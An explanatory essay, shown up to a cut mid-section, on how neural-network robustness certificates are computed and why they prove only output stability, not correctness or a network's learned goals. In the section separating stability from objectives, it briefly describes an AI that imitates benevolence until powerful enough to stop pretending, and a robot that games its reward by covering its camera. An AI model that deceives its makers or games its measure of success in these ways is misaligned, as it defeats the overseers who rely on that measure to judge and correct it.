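# Why robustness certificates reveal nothing about a neural network's goals

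## What a robustness certificate states and how it is computed

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on numerical weights, often millions of them, which an automatic training process sets from examples. A change to the input too small for a person to notice can flip a trained network's output. For example, a network that recognises a photograph of a stop sign may give another answer for an almost identical copy. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that, for one input, no change below a stated size can flip the output.

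Robustness certificates are among the few things anyone can prove about a trained network, but people can easily read too much into the word "certificate". Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, worry that users will take it as a promise of security that the mathematics does not support. Someone who wants to know whether an AI system pursues the goals its makers intended may also hope that any proof about the system settles part of that question. How much it settles depends on what the proof establishes.

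### From readable code to trained networks

Early writers on AI safety hoped for much more ambitious proofs. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues accepted that nobody could guarantee the outcome of an agent's dealings with the world. But they thought designers might still get strong guarantees about what the agent was trying to do, because chips execute code almost perfectly deterministically. Their example was Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Inspecting Deep Blue could not show that it would beat Kasparov, but it might well show that the program searched for winning positions rather than losing ones.

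They wanted proof because an AI that improves itself might make a million changes to its own code in a row, and any one of them could be catastrophic. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), a blog post by Luke Muehlhauser, reprints Yudkowsky's 2005 argument that a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten if the underlying logic is consistent. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the non-profit that published the 2010 paper. Muehlhauser warned that a formal specification may leave out something people care about and that the proof may contain a mistake. He still considered proof necessary, writing that an AI without one "definitely won't work". The website Self-Aware Systems' *we can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013) similarly supported proof, calling it the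 best current technique for guaranteeing safety.

All of this assumed that a system contained something a person could read. In a logic-based system, programmers write the knowledge and the rules of inference as statements with precise meanings, which a person can examine and a theorem prover can reason from. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), also by Muehlhauser, contrasted such systems with neural networks, whose weights give a reader almost no idea why the network produces a particular result. People in this circle expected this difficulty. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, a speaker guessed that the easiest route to general AI was "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrow algorithms, very unlike anything designed for safety from the start.

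The guess about machine learning proved correct, and verification had to adapt to programs that nobody could read. Armando Tacchella, interviewed in MIRI's *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems* (2014), had worked on an early attempt to verify networks with at most 20 hidden nodes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues moved to larger networks in *Reluplex* (2017). They thought it was impossible to reason about large networks by hand, so they built a program to do it. They applied it to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and proved, among other things, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

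That proof treats the network as a mathematical function and relates its inputs to its outputs. No line of code encodes a goal for the proof to examine. The proof also relied on the inputs being a few physical quantities, such as speed and course, which let the engineers define "far enough away". Nobody can define a picture of a stop sign in terms of pixel values. For inputs like images, researchers mostly turned to local robustness, which needs no such definition. A network is locally robust at an image if it gives the same output for every image close to it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a yearly competition in which this property recurs throughout the benchmarks, alongside monotonicity (a larger input yields a larger output), limits on the range of the output, and the stability of neural controllers.

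### The statement and what it leaves out

A classifier is a function f that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Inside, the network computes a score for every class, and f(x) is the class with the highest score. To say that two inputs are close, one needs a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm takes the largest change to any single coordinate, the ℓ2 norm takes the ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the changes to all coordinates. The set of inputs within distance ε of a chosen input x is a ball with centre x and radius ε. (In the ℓ∞ norm the "ball" is in fact a box.) A certificate for x at radius ε is a proof of the following statement:

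for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

A certified radius means little unless the norm is also given. Suppose a classifier outputs A when the first of two numbers exceeds the second, and B otherwise. At the input (0.8, 0.2) it outputs A, and flipping the output requires closing the gap of 0.6. Moving each number 0.3 toward the other closes it, so in the ℓ∞ norm certificates exist for every radius below 0.3. In ℓ2 the limit is the straight-line distance to the boundary, 0.6/√2 or about 0.42, and in ℓ1 it is the full 0.6.

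That calculation did not use the true label for (0.8, 0.2), which is the answer that competent human judges would give. The formula compares only two outputs of the network, f(x′) and f(x). As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, their tutorial on certification, a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

Papers define robustness certificates differently. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) uses the true label y, so a verifier has to show that f(x′) = y throughout the ball. Under this definition, a wrong prediction cannot receive a certificate, because the centre of the ball is already a counterexample. When the network is right at x, this definition agrees with the one that compares f(x′) with the network's own output, f(x). The two differ in use, where inputs are unlabelled and a verifier has only f(x) to compare against.

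Papers usually report certified robust accuracy, which does depend on the labels. It is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate of a given radius. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and a verifier finds certificates for 600 of those and for 40 of the 100 misclassified images. There are 640 certificates, but certified robust accuracy is 60% because it excludes the misclassified images. The figure reflects both agreement with human labels and stability, but the proofs establish only stability.

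Networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how many of their outputs a verifier can certify. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. All ten reached about 99.4% accuracy. Le and Cao ran a leading verifier on 100 test images per network, allowing five minutes per image. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, it certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across networks. The average was 81.6% at 0.006 and 22.3% at 0.008.

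### Three ways to compute a certificate

A ball contains infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot check them all. Every certification method instead uses an argument that covers all the inputs at once.

Interval bound propagation is the most direct. It pushes a range of values through the network in place of a single value. Take the A-or-B classifier again, now written as a small network that computes the score

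ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1)

and answers A when the score is positive. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a common building block that passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. At (0.8, 0.2) the score is 0.6. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, x1 lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3. The difference x1 − x2 then lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and the first ReLU leaves it alone. The opposite difference is always negative, so the second ReLU gives 0. The score stays in [0.4, 0.8], the answer stays A, and that is the certificate. With a radius of 0.35 the ranges widen to [0.45, 1.15] and [−0.15, 0.55]. The first ReLU can now give anything from 0 to 1.3 and the second anything from 0 to 0.1, so the score lies somewhere in [−0.1, 1.3]. That range includes negative numbers and the method yields no certificate. In this case none exists, because at (0.45, 0.55)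 the answer really is B.

A Lipschitz bound works from a single fact about the whole network. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. If the winning score leads the runner-up by a comfortable margin, and the scores can only change slowly, then the input has to travel some way before the order can change. For the ℓ2 norm, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as

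(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2).

The √2 is there because a change to the input can lower the top score and raise the second at the same time. With scores of 2.0 and 1.3 and L = 1, the radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. One run of the network gives both scores, so computing the certificate takes very little computation once L is known.

A good L is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid L, but usually one far larger than necessary. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give an L of 1,024, which shrinks the radius in the example from 0.49 to about 0.0005. The method therefore suits networks whose designers have limited every layer's constant to at most 1 and then trained for large margins. A standard network may have a much larger margin at an input but lose it within a much smaller distance.

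Randomized smoothing gives up on analysing the network and changes it instead. It takes any base classifier, runs it on many copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added, and outputs the class that wins the most votes. This voting procedure is a new classifier, the smoothed classifier. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and pA and pB are the probabilities of the top two classes under noise, then the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

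(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The idea is that a small shift of the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so a lopsided vote cannot turn over. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, about 0.64.

In practice, researchers estimate pA and pB from a sample and put cautious bounds into the formula, as Cullen and colleagues describe. If the base classifier assigns 900 of 1,000 noisy copies to class A in a two-class problem, pA is at least about 0.87 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius drops to about 0.56. The result therefore holds only with the stated confidence and only for the smoothed classifier. A tiny change to the input may still flip the base classifier's prediction. But the method works on almost any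 architecture because it uses only the network's outputs.

### Sound and complete verifiers, and what completeness costs

A sound verifier never certifies a false statement. A complete verifier, given enough time, proves every true statement of the kind it handles and refutes every false one, normally by producing a counterexample. Interval and Lipschitz bounds are not complete. They are sound in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors on real machines can make them unsound. Randomized smoothing is sound only up to its stated confidence.

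Interval propagation is incomplete, so it can fail to prove a true statement. If the small network above adds its two ReLUs instead of subtracting one from the other, and the radius stays at 0.35, the sum never exceeds 1.3, because the two ReLUs can never both be positive. Interval propagation loses that information. It adds the two maxima, 1.3 and 0.1, and gets 1.4, so it cannot prove that the sum stays below 1.35. Splitting the problem into two cases proves it. Where x1 is at least x2, the second ReLU is 0 and the sum is at most 1.3. Where x1 is smaller, the first ReLU is 0 and the sum is at most 0.1. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, applies this principle at scale. According to Ladner and colleagues, it combines fast bounds that are tighter than plain intervals with branch and bound, which systematically splits the cases that the bounds alone cannot settle.

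Splitting is also what makes verification slow. Each ReLU is either active (passing its input through) or inactive (giving 0), and once every ReLU has a fixed state, the whole network is linear and easy to analyse. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified had 300 ReLUs each, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 10⁹⁰. Their algorithm finished because most ReLUs never needed splitting, but they also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no method should be expected to finish quickly on every network. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, and a fast general method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for all the others.

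The proof translates a classic logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, 3-SAT, one looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c". Write true as 1 and false as 0, and let a small piece of network compute

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c)).

The result is 0 if all three parts of the clause fail and 1 otherwise. The results for n clauses add up to n only if the values satisfy every clause, so an input that makes the output n solves the puzzle. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether such an input exists would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

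In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired gaps in the original proof. One gap involved the gadget that forces each input close to 0 or 1, which the construction needs because network inputs are real numbers. The published gadget also accepted 0.5, and setting every variable to 0.5 makes every clause come out as satisfied, whatever the puzzle. If inputs are limited to values between 0 and 1, a stricter condition on the gadget's output excludes 0.5. Sälzer and Lange also traced the difficulty more precisely to guessing which ReLUs are active, since everything after the guess is ordinary linear programming. The problem is already hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

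Later work rules out several ways around this difficulty. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks only four nodes wide. If such a network runs repeatedly on its own output, as when a neural controller steers a machine step by step, and the number of steps is unlimited, then no algorithm can decide in every case whether it ever reaches a given region. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) finds that hard cases remain when suitably small random noise is added to the weights. Approximation is also hard in the general case. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the true robust radius.

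Deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. A certificate states that no such input exists, and deciding whether that is true is coNP-complete. Running the network once is enough to confirm a counterexample, but confirming that there are none may require checking a proof with an enormous number of cases, and nobody knows a general way to keep such proofs short.

### Stability, correctness, objective and conduct elsewhere

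Even a sound, complete and fast verifier would prove only the formula it was given. People tend to confuse four claims about a system when it is called "certified", and those claims need different evidence.

A certificate proves that a network's output is stable within one ball of inputs. Whether that output is correct also depends on the true label. Proving correctness throughout the ball therefore requires two more premises, that the network is right at the centre and that the true label is the same everywhere in the ball. Both premises rely on human judgement.

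Saying that a system has the intended objective is a different kind of claim. The intended objective is what the makers want the system to bring about. The learned goal is what the trained system's outputs and actions steer toward across situations, including ones unlike its training. Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot to leave floors clean, and measures success by how little dirt the robot's camera shows. The intended objective is a clean floor, but the learned goal might be either a clean floor or a camera image without dirt. As long as cleaning is the only way to get a clean image, the robot behaves the same way with either goal. A certificate that slight noise in the camera image does not change the steering command could hold in both cases. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues raised a sharper version of this worry, warning that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was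 powerful enough to stop pretending.

The last claim is that the system acts well on inputs it encounters in deployment that lie outside every certified ball. Stability does not imply this, and it is also separate from what the system's objective is. A robot that steers toward clean floors can still drive off an unfamiliar staircase. A robot that steers toward a dirt-free camera image can clean well for years, until someone leaves a cloth within reach and it covers its camera.

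## The view that a certificate proves stability and nothing more

Some researchers hold that a certificate shows only that the network's output stays the same inside the ball, and that any further conclusion needs a different kind of evidence. Cullen and colleagues argue for this view on security grounds. Papers often describe a certified radius as a minimum distance to the nearest adversarial example, an input that someone has altered so that the network gets it wrong. Cullen and colleagues point out that this description assumes the network was right about the original input. The certificate only gives a minimum distance to the nearest input with a different output, and that output may be the correct one.

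Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a stop sign until a network classifies it as a speed limit sign. If the altered photograph is far enough from any input that the network classifies differently, a verifier can certify it like any other input. The nearest photograph with a different output may be one that the network correctly classifies as a stop sign. In that case, the certified radius is a lower bound on how much the altered photograph must change before the network classifies it correctly, and the user can't tell from the certificate that the current answer is wrong.

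If the user knows the attacker's limits, a certificate can rule out that an attack changed the network's output. Suppose no attacker can change an input by more than 0.1, and the input that arrives has a certificate of radius 0.1. The original input must lie inside the certified ball, so the network would have given it the same output. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but the shared output may still be wrong for both inputs. They also accept that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller certified radii, because such inputs usually lie close to a decision boundary. They regard this as a rule of thumb without theoretical support, and think only the absence of a certificate gives users reliable information to act on.

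### Certificates for wrong answers

Cullen and colleagues illustrate the point with a classifier that takes no account of its input. It gives every input the same class, with a fixed probability of 0.75. Even if the remaining 0.25 all goes to one other class, the formula for randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 yields a radius of

0.25 × (0.674 + 0.674) ≈ 0.34

at every input. The true distance to a different output is infinite, since no input gets one. On a test set with ten equally common classes, this classifier is right 10% of the time. It has a certificate for every test image, and the certificates would be just as valid if its one answer were a different class.

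*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) makes a related point using a constant classifier, which gives every input the same label. A good classifier has to ignore changes that do not matter and respond to changes that do, but a constant classifier ignores both. Certification tests only whether a classifier ignores changes, so it cannot distinguish a classifier that ignores only irrelevant changes from one that ignores everything.

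Certified robust accuracy would expose the constant classifier, but only on labelled images. Brau and colleagues write that certifying correctness would require access to the true label at the moment of use, and that no current method comes close. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) has the same limit for networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. Its methods certify measures of accuracy on labelled images, but for images in use they certify a different quantity, which the paper calls stability.

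The word "certificate" can also refer to something weaker than stability. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, studied EEGNet, a small network that predicts from the brain's electrical signals which of four movements a person is imagining. Across nine people, its accuracy averaged 59%, against 25% for guessing. Bindra then searched for small changes to the signals that would cause mistakes. Changes of size 0.25 cut accuracy by 25.7 percentage points, yet the certificate check passed for all nine people at every size tested.

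A robustness certificate for those signals would have made such a drop impossible, but Bindra's check confirms only that the network's scores move no further than a Lipschitz bound L allows, which is true of any valid L, however large. If L is 100, a change of size 0.25 may move the scores by up to 25, which could change the answer when the winning class leads by 2. Bindra also counted the signals whose lead was large enough to guarantee an unchanged answer and found none for changes of any size above zero, so no output with a robustness certificate changed in this study. Bindra calls the result a gap rather than a contradiction and attributes it partly to a loose bound. The study is therefore weak evidence about robustness certificates, but it is a good reason to read the formula behind any check called a robustness certificate.

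### Certified mistakes on handwritten digits

In the examples so far, the network is either wrong at the centre of the ball or has no real certificate. A more surprising result also supports the strict view. In that result, the network is right at the centre, and the certificate guarantees that it is wrong elsewhere in the ball.

Jacobsen and colleagues give a simple case. MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose a classifier turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white before passing the image to a network. If an image is already pure black and white, this step removes any change of less than 0.5 per pixel. The classifier therefore has a certificate of ℓ∞ radius 0.49 for such images, without any need for a verifier. But someone can add grey strokes of brightness 0.45 to a white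 1 on a black background so that people see a 4, and the network will still receive the original 1.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), by the same five researchers, reports tests on real networks. The researchers wanted images that are close to an MNIST digit in the chosen norm but look like a different digit to people. They made some with a program, starting from 100 random test digits. For each one, the program applied small rotations, shifts and changes of shape and size to training images of other digits, and picked the version closest to the test digit. It then moved each pixel of the test digit toward that version, by at most 0.3 in one set of images and 0.4 in another. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the same kind of limit.

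Forty people then judged the images. Each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a label and that label differed from the original. The judges were reliable: they all agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% of them agreed on the other two. The alterations succeeded at these rates:

| How the images were made | Largest change to any pixel | Share with a new label |
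|---|---|---|
| By program | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| By program | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues gave the images with changes of up to 0.4 to a network that Zhang and colleagues had published in 2019. That network had a certified robust accuracy of 87% at this radius. On the 100 images made by the program, its output matched the original test label 96% of the time but the judges' labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it matched the judges' labels 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

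These two figures are what one would expect from a network that almost never changes its answer, because the judges gave new labels to 37% and 88% of the images, leaving 63% and 12% with their original labels. The proof was correct and the network behaved as proved. If a ball contains both a 3 and an image that people read as a 5, any classifier certified for that ball gives both images the same answer, so the certificate proves that the classifier misclassifies at least one of them.

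The researchers chose these images to cause errors, so 12% does not estimate how the network would do on everyday handwriting. But one exception disproves a claim about every input in a ball. The hand-made images started from randomly selected test digits, and for 88% of those digits, the ball of radius 0.4 contained an image that people read as a different digit. No classifier could be both stable and right throughout any of those balls. So a reported 87% at that radius cannot mean that the network agrees with people throughout 87% of the balls.

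### Repeat studies and the role of training

Tramèr and colleagues also argued that training a network to be robust makes this problem worse. Among images made by the program that had fooled people at 0.4, an undefended network agreed with the judges on 51%, while Binary-ABS, one of the networks most robust to ℓ∞ changes, agreed on 8%. But the comparison depends on which undefended network is used. In the 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, the undefended network and most of the robust networks agreed with the judges on none of the images with changes of up to 0.3. In the 2020 paper, a different undefended network agreed on 33% of such images.

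*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) later removed that difficulty by using one architecture throughout. A network trained on MNIST in the ordinary way agreed with human labels on 80.0% of Tramèr and colleagues' hand-made images. Training against small perturbations lowered that agreement to 57.9%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary digits only from 99.9% to 96.2%.

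Rauter and colleagues also criticised the program that generates the altered images, because the labels it assigns often differ from what people see. They had ten people relabel 500 of its images and found that the human labels worked better for training. This criticism does not undermine the result about the certified network, because Tramèr and colleagues scored that network against human judgments.

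In the same study, Rauter and colleagues trained a network both against small perturbations and on the 500 relabelled images. It resisted 79% of the small perturbations and agreed with people on 71% of the hand-made images, so a network can do fairly well on both. But they tested only one small network on an easy dataset, and they measured the 79% by attacking the network, not with certificates.

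### How a classifier can be stable, accurate and wrong

It may seem odd that a network can ignore what makes a 3 a 3 and still score well on test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain it with a small mathematical model. Each input has a feature x1, which is either 1/2 or −1/2, and the true label is simply its sign. A second feature, x2, is either 1 or −1. It has no influence on the true label, but it tends to have the same sign as x1. (The full model also contains many noisy features and a few labelling mistakes, which do not matter for this argument.)

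How often x2 matches the true label depends on a number k. The probability is

(1 + 1/k) / 2.

In the real world k is large, say 100, and x2 matches the label 50.5% of the time. But people who build datasets discard odd cases and put everything in a standard format, which can strengthen accidental patterns. Tramèr and colleagues represent this cleaning by reducing k to 1 + α, where α is small. With α = 0.02, x2 matches the label about 99% of the time.

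Now compare a classifier that outputs the sign of x1 with one that outputs the sign of x2. Distances are in the ℓ∞ norm.

| | Uses x1 | Uses x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the tidied data | 100% | 99% |
| Accuracy in the world at large | 100% | 50.5% |
| Certificates exist for every radius below | 0.5 | 1 |
| Certified robust accuracy at radius 0.6 | 0% | 99% |

The input (0.5, 1) has a positive true label, but lowering x1 by 0.6, to −0.1, makes the true label negative. The classifier that uses x1 correctly changes its answer, while the one that uses x2 keeps its answer and is certified to do so throughout the ball of radius 0.6 around the input. Ranking the two by certified robust accuracy at radius 0.6 would favor the x2 classifier, even though it ignores the only feature that determines the true label. At radius 0.4, the x1 classifier would rank higher, but only by 100% to 99%.

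Real datasets seem to contain features like x2. Tramèr and colleagues mention the number of bright pixels in an image. In general that number should be a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, and small changes to the pixels hardly affect it. MNIST digits are also centred and straightened, so the dataset may never include the awkward images that a network relying on such a feature would get wrong.

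One possible remedy, based on the model, is to vary x2 at random during training so that only x1 remains useful. For digits, Tramèr and colleagues tried slightly rotating and shifting the training images. The resulting networks agreed with the judges more often than other robust networks did, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network. The remedy also requires someone to know in advance which features should not matter.

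### Choosing a smaller radius

One could reply that a radius of 0.4 is too large, and that the true label never changes within a small enough ball. In the two-feature model, any radius below 0.5 is small enough. For real images, someone has to find the limit.

The norm of a change is a poor guide to whether it alters what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch in which a change of ℓ2 norm 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm is invisible. A classifier that labels the goldfinch correctly and is stable against every change of that size would have to label the pineapple a goldfinch too.

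Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect measure of distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned with human judgement if, for any input, every input with the same true label is closer than every input with a different one. With such a distance for digits, one could store a single example of each digit and give any new image the label of the closest example, and this would always be right. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could define the distance between two images as 0 if they have the same label and 1 otherwise, which satisfies the definition.

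The lemma's definition of alignment is much stricter than a certificate needs. Under that definition, every 3 must be closer to a given 3 than any 5 is. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that data can fail this test even when the classes are well apart, since an image may lie closer to some image of another class than to images of its own. A certificate guarantees correct answers if no image with a different label lies within the chosen radius of the central image. The lemma rules out an easy distance that works everywhere, but leaves open whether small balls are safe.

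Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, offer the best evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and stable. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels in four standard datasets. The closest pair of training images was 0.737 apart in MNIST and 0.212 apart in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Both distances are more than twice the radii researchers commonly use on these datasets, which are 0.1 and 0.031. They also proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is fully accurate and stable up to a distance of r. It assigns each input to the class with the closest member. An input that has moved by less than r from its own class is still more than r away from every other class, so the classifier's answer cannot change.

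By this reasoning, MNIST should allow a perfect classifier up to a radius of about 0.37, half of 0.737. Yet at a radius of only 0.3, Tramèr and colleagues' judges gave new labels to 21% of the program's images and 26% of the hand-made ones. The findings are compatible because Yang and colleagues measured only the distances between images in the dataset. An image outside any dataset may lie close to one of those images and still look like a different digit to people. Their classifier would label every MNIST image correctly but still be wrong, by human standards, inside some of its balls.

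The problem is smaller but still present at the radii researchers commonly use. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their best CIFAR-10 network at the standard radius of 8/255, and the attack succeeded on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 then classified the altered images. By their criteria, 727 no longer fitted the original label. In 39% of those, roughly 280 images or 3% of the test set, most of the human judges made the same wrong choice as the network, because the picture now seemed to show something else. If a network were certified to keep the original label everywhere within that radius of those test images, it would disagree with most of the judges on some of the altered versions. The estimate is rough because there were only three human judges, all involved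 in the research.

A different mismatch appears at smaller radii. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN to search for small changes to MNIST images that change a network's answer. For one network at a radius of 0.03, they found 695 such inputs. A manual check suggested that a person would accept the network's new answer for 79 of them, about 11%. In some cases the original digit was already ambiguous, such as a 0 that could pass for a 6. A smaller radius would not help in those cases, because the true label of the original image is unclear. Under the usual definition the network is still unstable there, although neither of its answers is a mistake.

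Afzal and colleagues responded by changing the specification. They had nine other classifiers vote on each original image and accepted any label with at least three votes. The verifier then searched only for answers outside that set. For the same network and radius, the share of violations it found that were acceptable answers fell to about 3% (22 of 682). This kind of proof is closer to what people care about, but it relies on the nine classifiers' votes to determine which labels are plausible.

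The smaller radius is therefore a good reply for clear images, where a certificate around a correct answer usually means that nearby answers are correct too. But the certificate does not show that the network has learned the right features. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, even networks trained to resist changes of less than 0.1 did worse than an undefended network on images with larger changes. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes helps with large changes that leave a network's answer the same. A smaller radius also means that a certificate covers fewer inputs.

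### Whether partial protection is enough

Cullen and colleagues consider two objections to their position. One is that partial protection is better than none, so certificates improve security even if they do not make a system fully secure. They agree in principle but expect certificates to produce "security theater" in practice, because people who believe that a system has a guarantee may neglect other defences or stop improving the model.

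The other objection is that researchers are not responsible for what the public expects, because certification is still a specialist tool. Cullen and colleagues reply that even specialists need to understand its limits, and that decisions about AI systems often involve people without technical training.

Both replies are predictions about how people will behave, and Cullen and colleagues report no study of people who use certificates. Their firmer argument does not depend on anyone's misunderstanding. If a certificate shows that no input within 0.3 changes the output, an attacker can skip that region and search further out. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

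Stability is still valuable. A medical scanner is useless if invisible noise flips its diagnosis, and a certificate can rule out such a flip for a given scan.

### From correct answers to the intended objective

A network could correctly classify every labelled image, and every point in the certified ball around each one, without having the objective its makers intended.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, construct two models that no test of their outputs on the available data can distinguish. One input coordinate is zero throughout those data, like a sensor that reads zero under normal conditions. One model ignores this coordinate and the other gives it a large weight. Their outputs, and therefore their accuracy and confidence, are identical while the coordinate is zero, but the outputs diverge when it becomes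 nonzero. The researchers conclude that distinguishing such models in advance requires looking at how they compute their answers.

Shakhovska and colleagues go too far when they include certified robustness among the guarantees that their theorem covers, because a certified ball contains inputs on which the sensor is slightly active. Suppose one classifier outputs the sign of x1, which is 1 or −1 in the data, and another outputs the sign of x1 − 3v, where v is the sensor reading. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the second classifier's score can move by at most 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, which is too little to change its answer, so both classifiers have certificates everywhere. At a radius of 0.3, the score can move by 1.2, and only the first classifier keeps its certificates. Certificates can therefore reveal a hidden difference if the radius is large enough. At the smaller radius they reveal nothing, even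 though the second classifier gives a negative answer to every input when v reaches 1.

Sometimes the labels record the wrong thing. Shakhovska and colleagues mention a medical model that used cost as a substitute for health need. A hospital that wants to find the patients who most need care might train a network on records of whose treatment cost the most. If the sickest patients in those records were also the most expensive to treat, a network that had learned to find expensive patients and one that had learned to find sick patients could both match every label and have the same certificate around every record. The two networks would give different results for someone who is very ill but has never been able to afford much treatment.

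## The view that certificates are a first step toward wider guarantees

Other researchers accept that a robustness certificate proves only stability, but see stability as the easiest property to start with. A verifier that can prove one formula about a network can prove others, and researchers can gradually bring those formulas closer to what people want from the system. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a post about their work at DeepMind, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) compare this to debugging ordinary software. A bug is any behaviour that departs from the specification, and a network can have many specifications, including stability under small changes, safety constraints and agreement with the laws of physics. They call small changes to images an excellent "testbed" for developing the methods.

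### Other specifications for the same verifier

Kohli and colleagues treat verification as a search for the worst violation. The verifier calculates an upper bound, across all the inputs in question, on a quantity that is positive whenever the network breaks the specification. If the bound is negative, none of them breaks the specification. For a robustness certificate, the quantity is the runner-up class's score minus the winning class's score.

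The same method works for a law of physics. Suppose a network predicts how high a ball will bounce when someone drops it from a height of h metres, and computes

0.7h + 0.1 × ReLU(h − 1).

A dropped ball can't bounce higher than it started, so the network's prediction minus the drop height h, which is −0.3h + 0.1 × ReLU(h − 1), must never be positive. For heights between 1 and 2 metres, the first term is at most −0.3 and the second is at most 0.1, so the total is at most −0.2 and the network meets the condition throughout that range. The proof doesn't need a labelled example or a neighbourhood around one. But a network that predicts a bounce of 0 for every height would also pass, much as a constant classifier passes every stability test.

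Kohli and colleagues also used such limits during training, adjusting the weights to lower the worst possible violation. Engineers can therefore train networks to be easier to verify.

They wanted proofs because testing can miss rare failures. In one experiment they describe, agents navigated three-dimensional mazes as well as people did on average. Random tests almost never turned up a maze that the agents were likely to fail, but a deliberate search found some that were surprisingly simple. A better search finds more failures but cannot show that none remain.

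Kohli and colleagues did not think people could write down every specification in advance. They acknowledged that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, and expected that more capable systems would have to learn part of their specifications from human feedback.

### Specifying the whole system

One way around this difficulty is to specify what the whole system must do, without specifying its parts. An engineer who cannot define a pedestrian in terms of pixels can still require a car to stop before it hits anything. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) recommend this approach in their position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Clark Barrett, a co-author, helped verify the aircraft networks in 2017.

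A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the brakes respond half a second after the camera network reports an obstacle, the car travels another 10 metres before it starts to slow. The network therefore has to report every obstacle in the car's path while the obstacle is at least 35 metres away. The network can meet this requirement even if it mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist.

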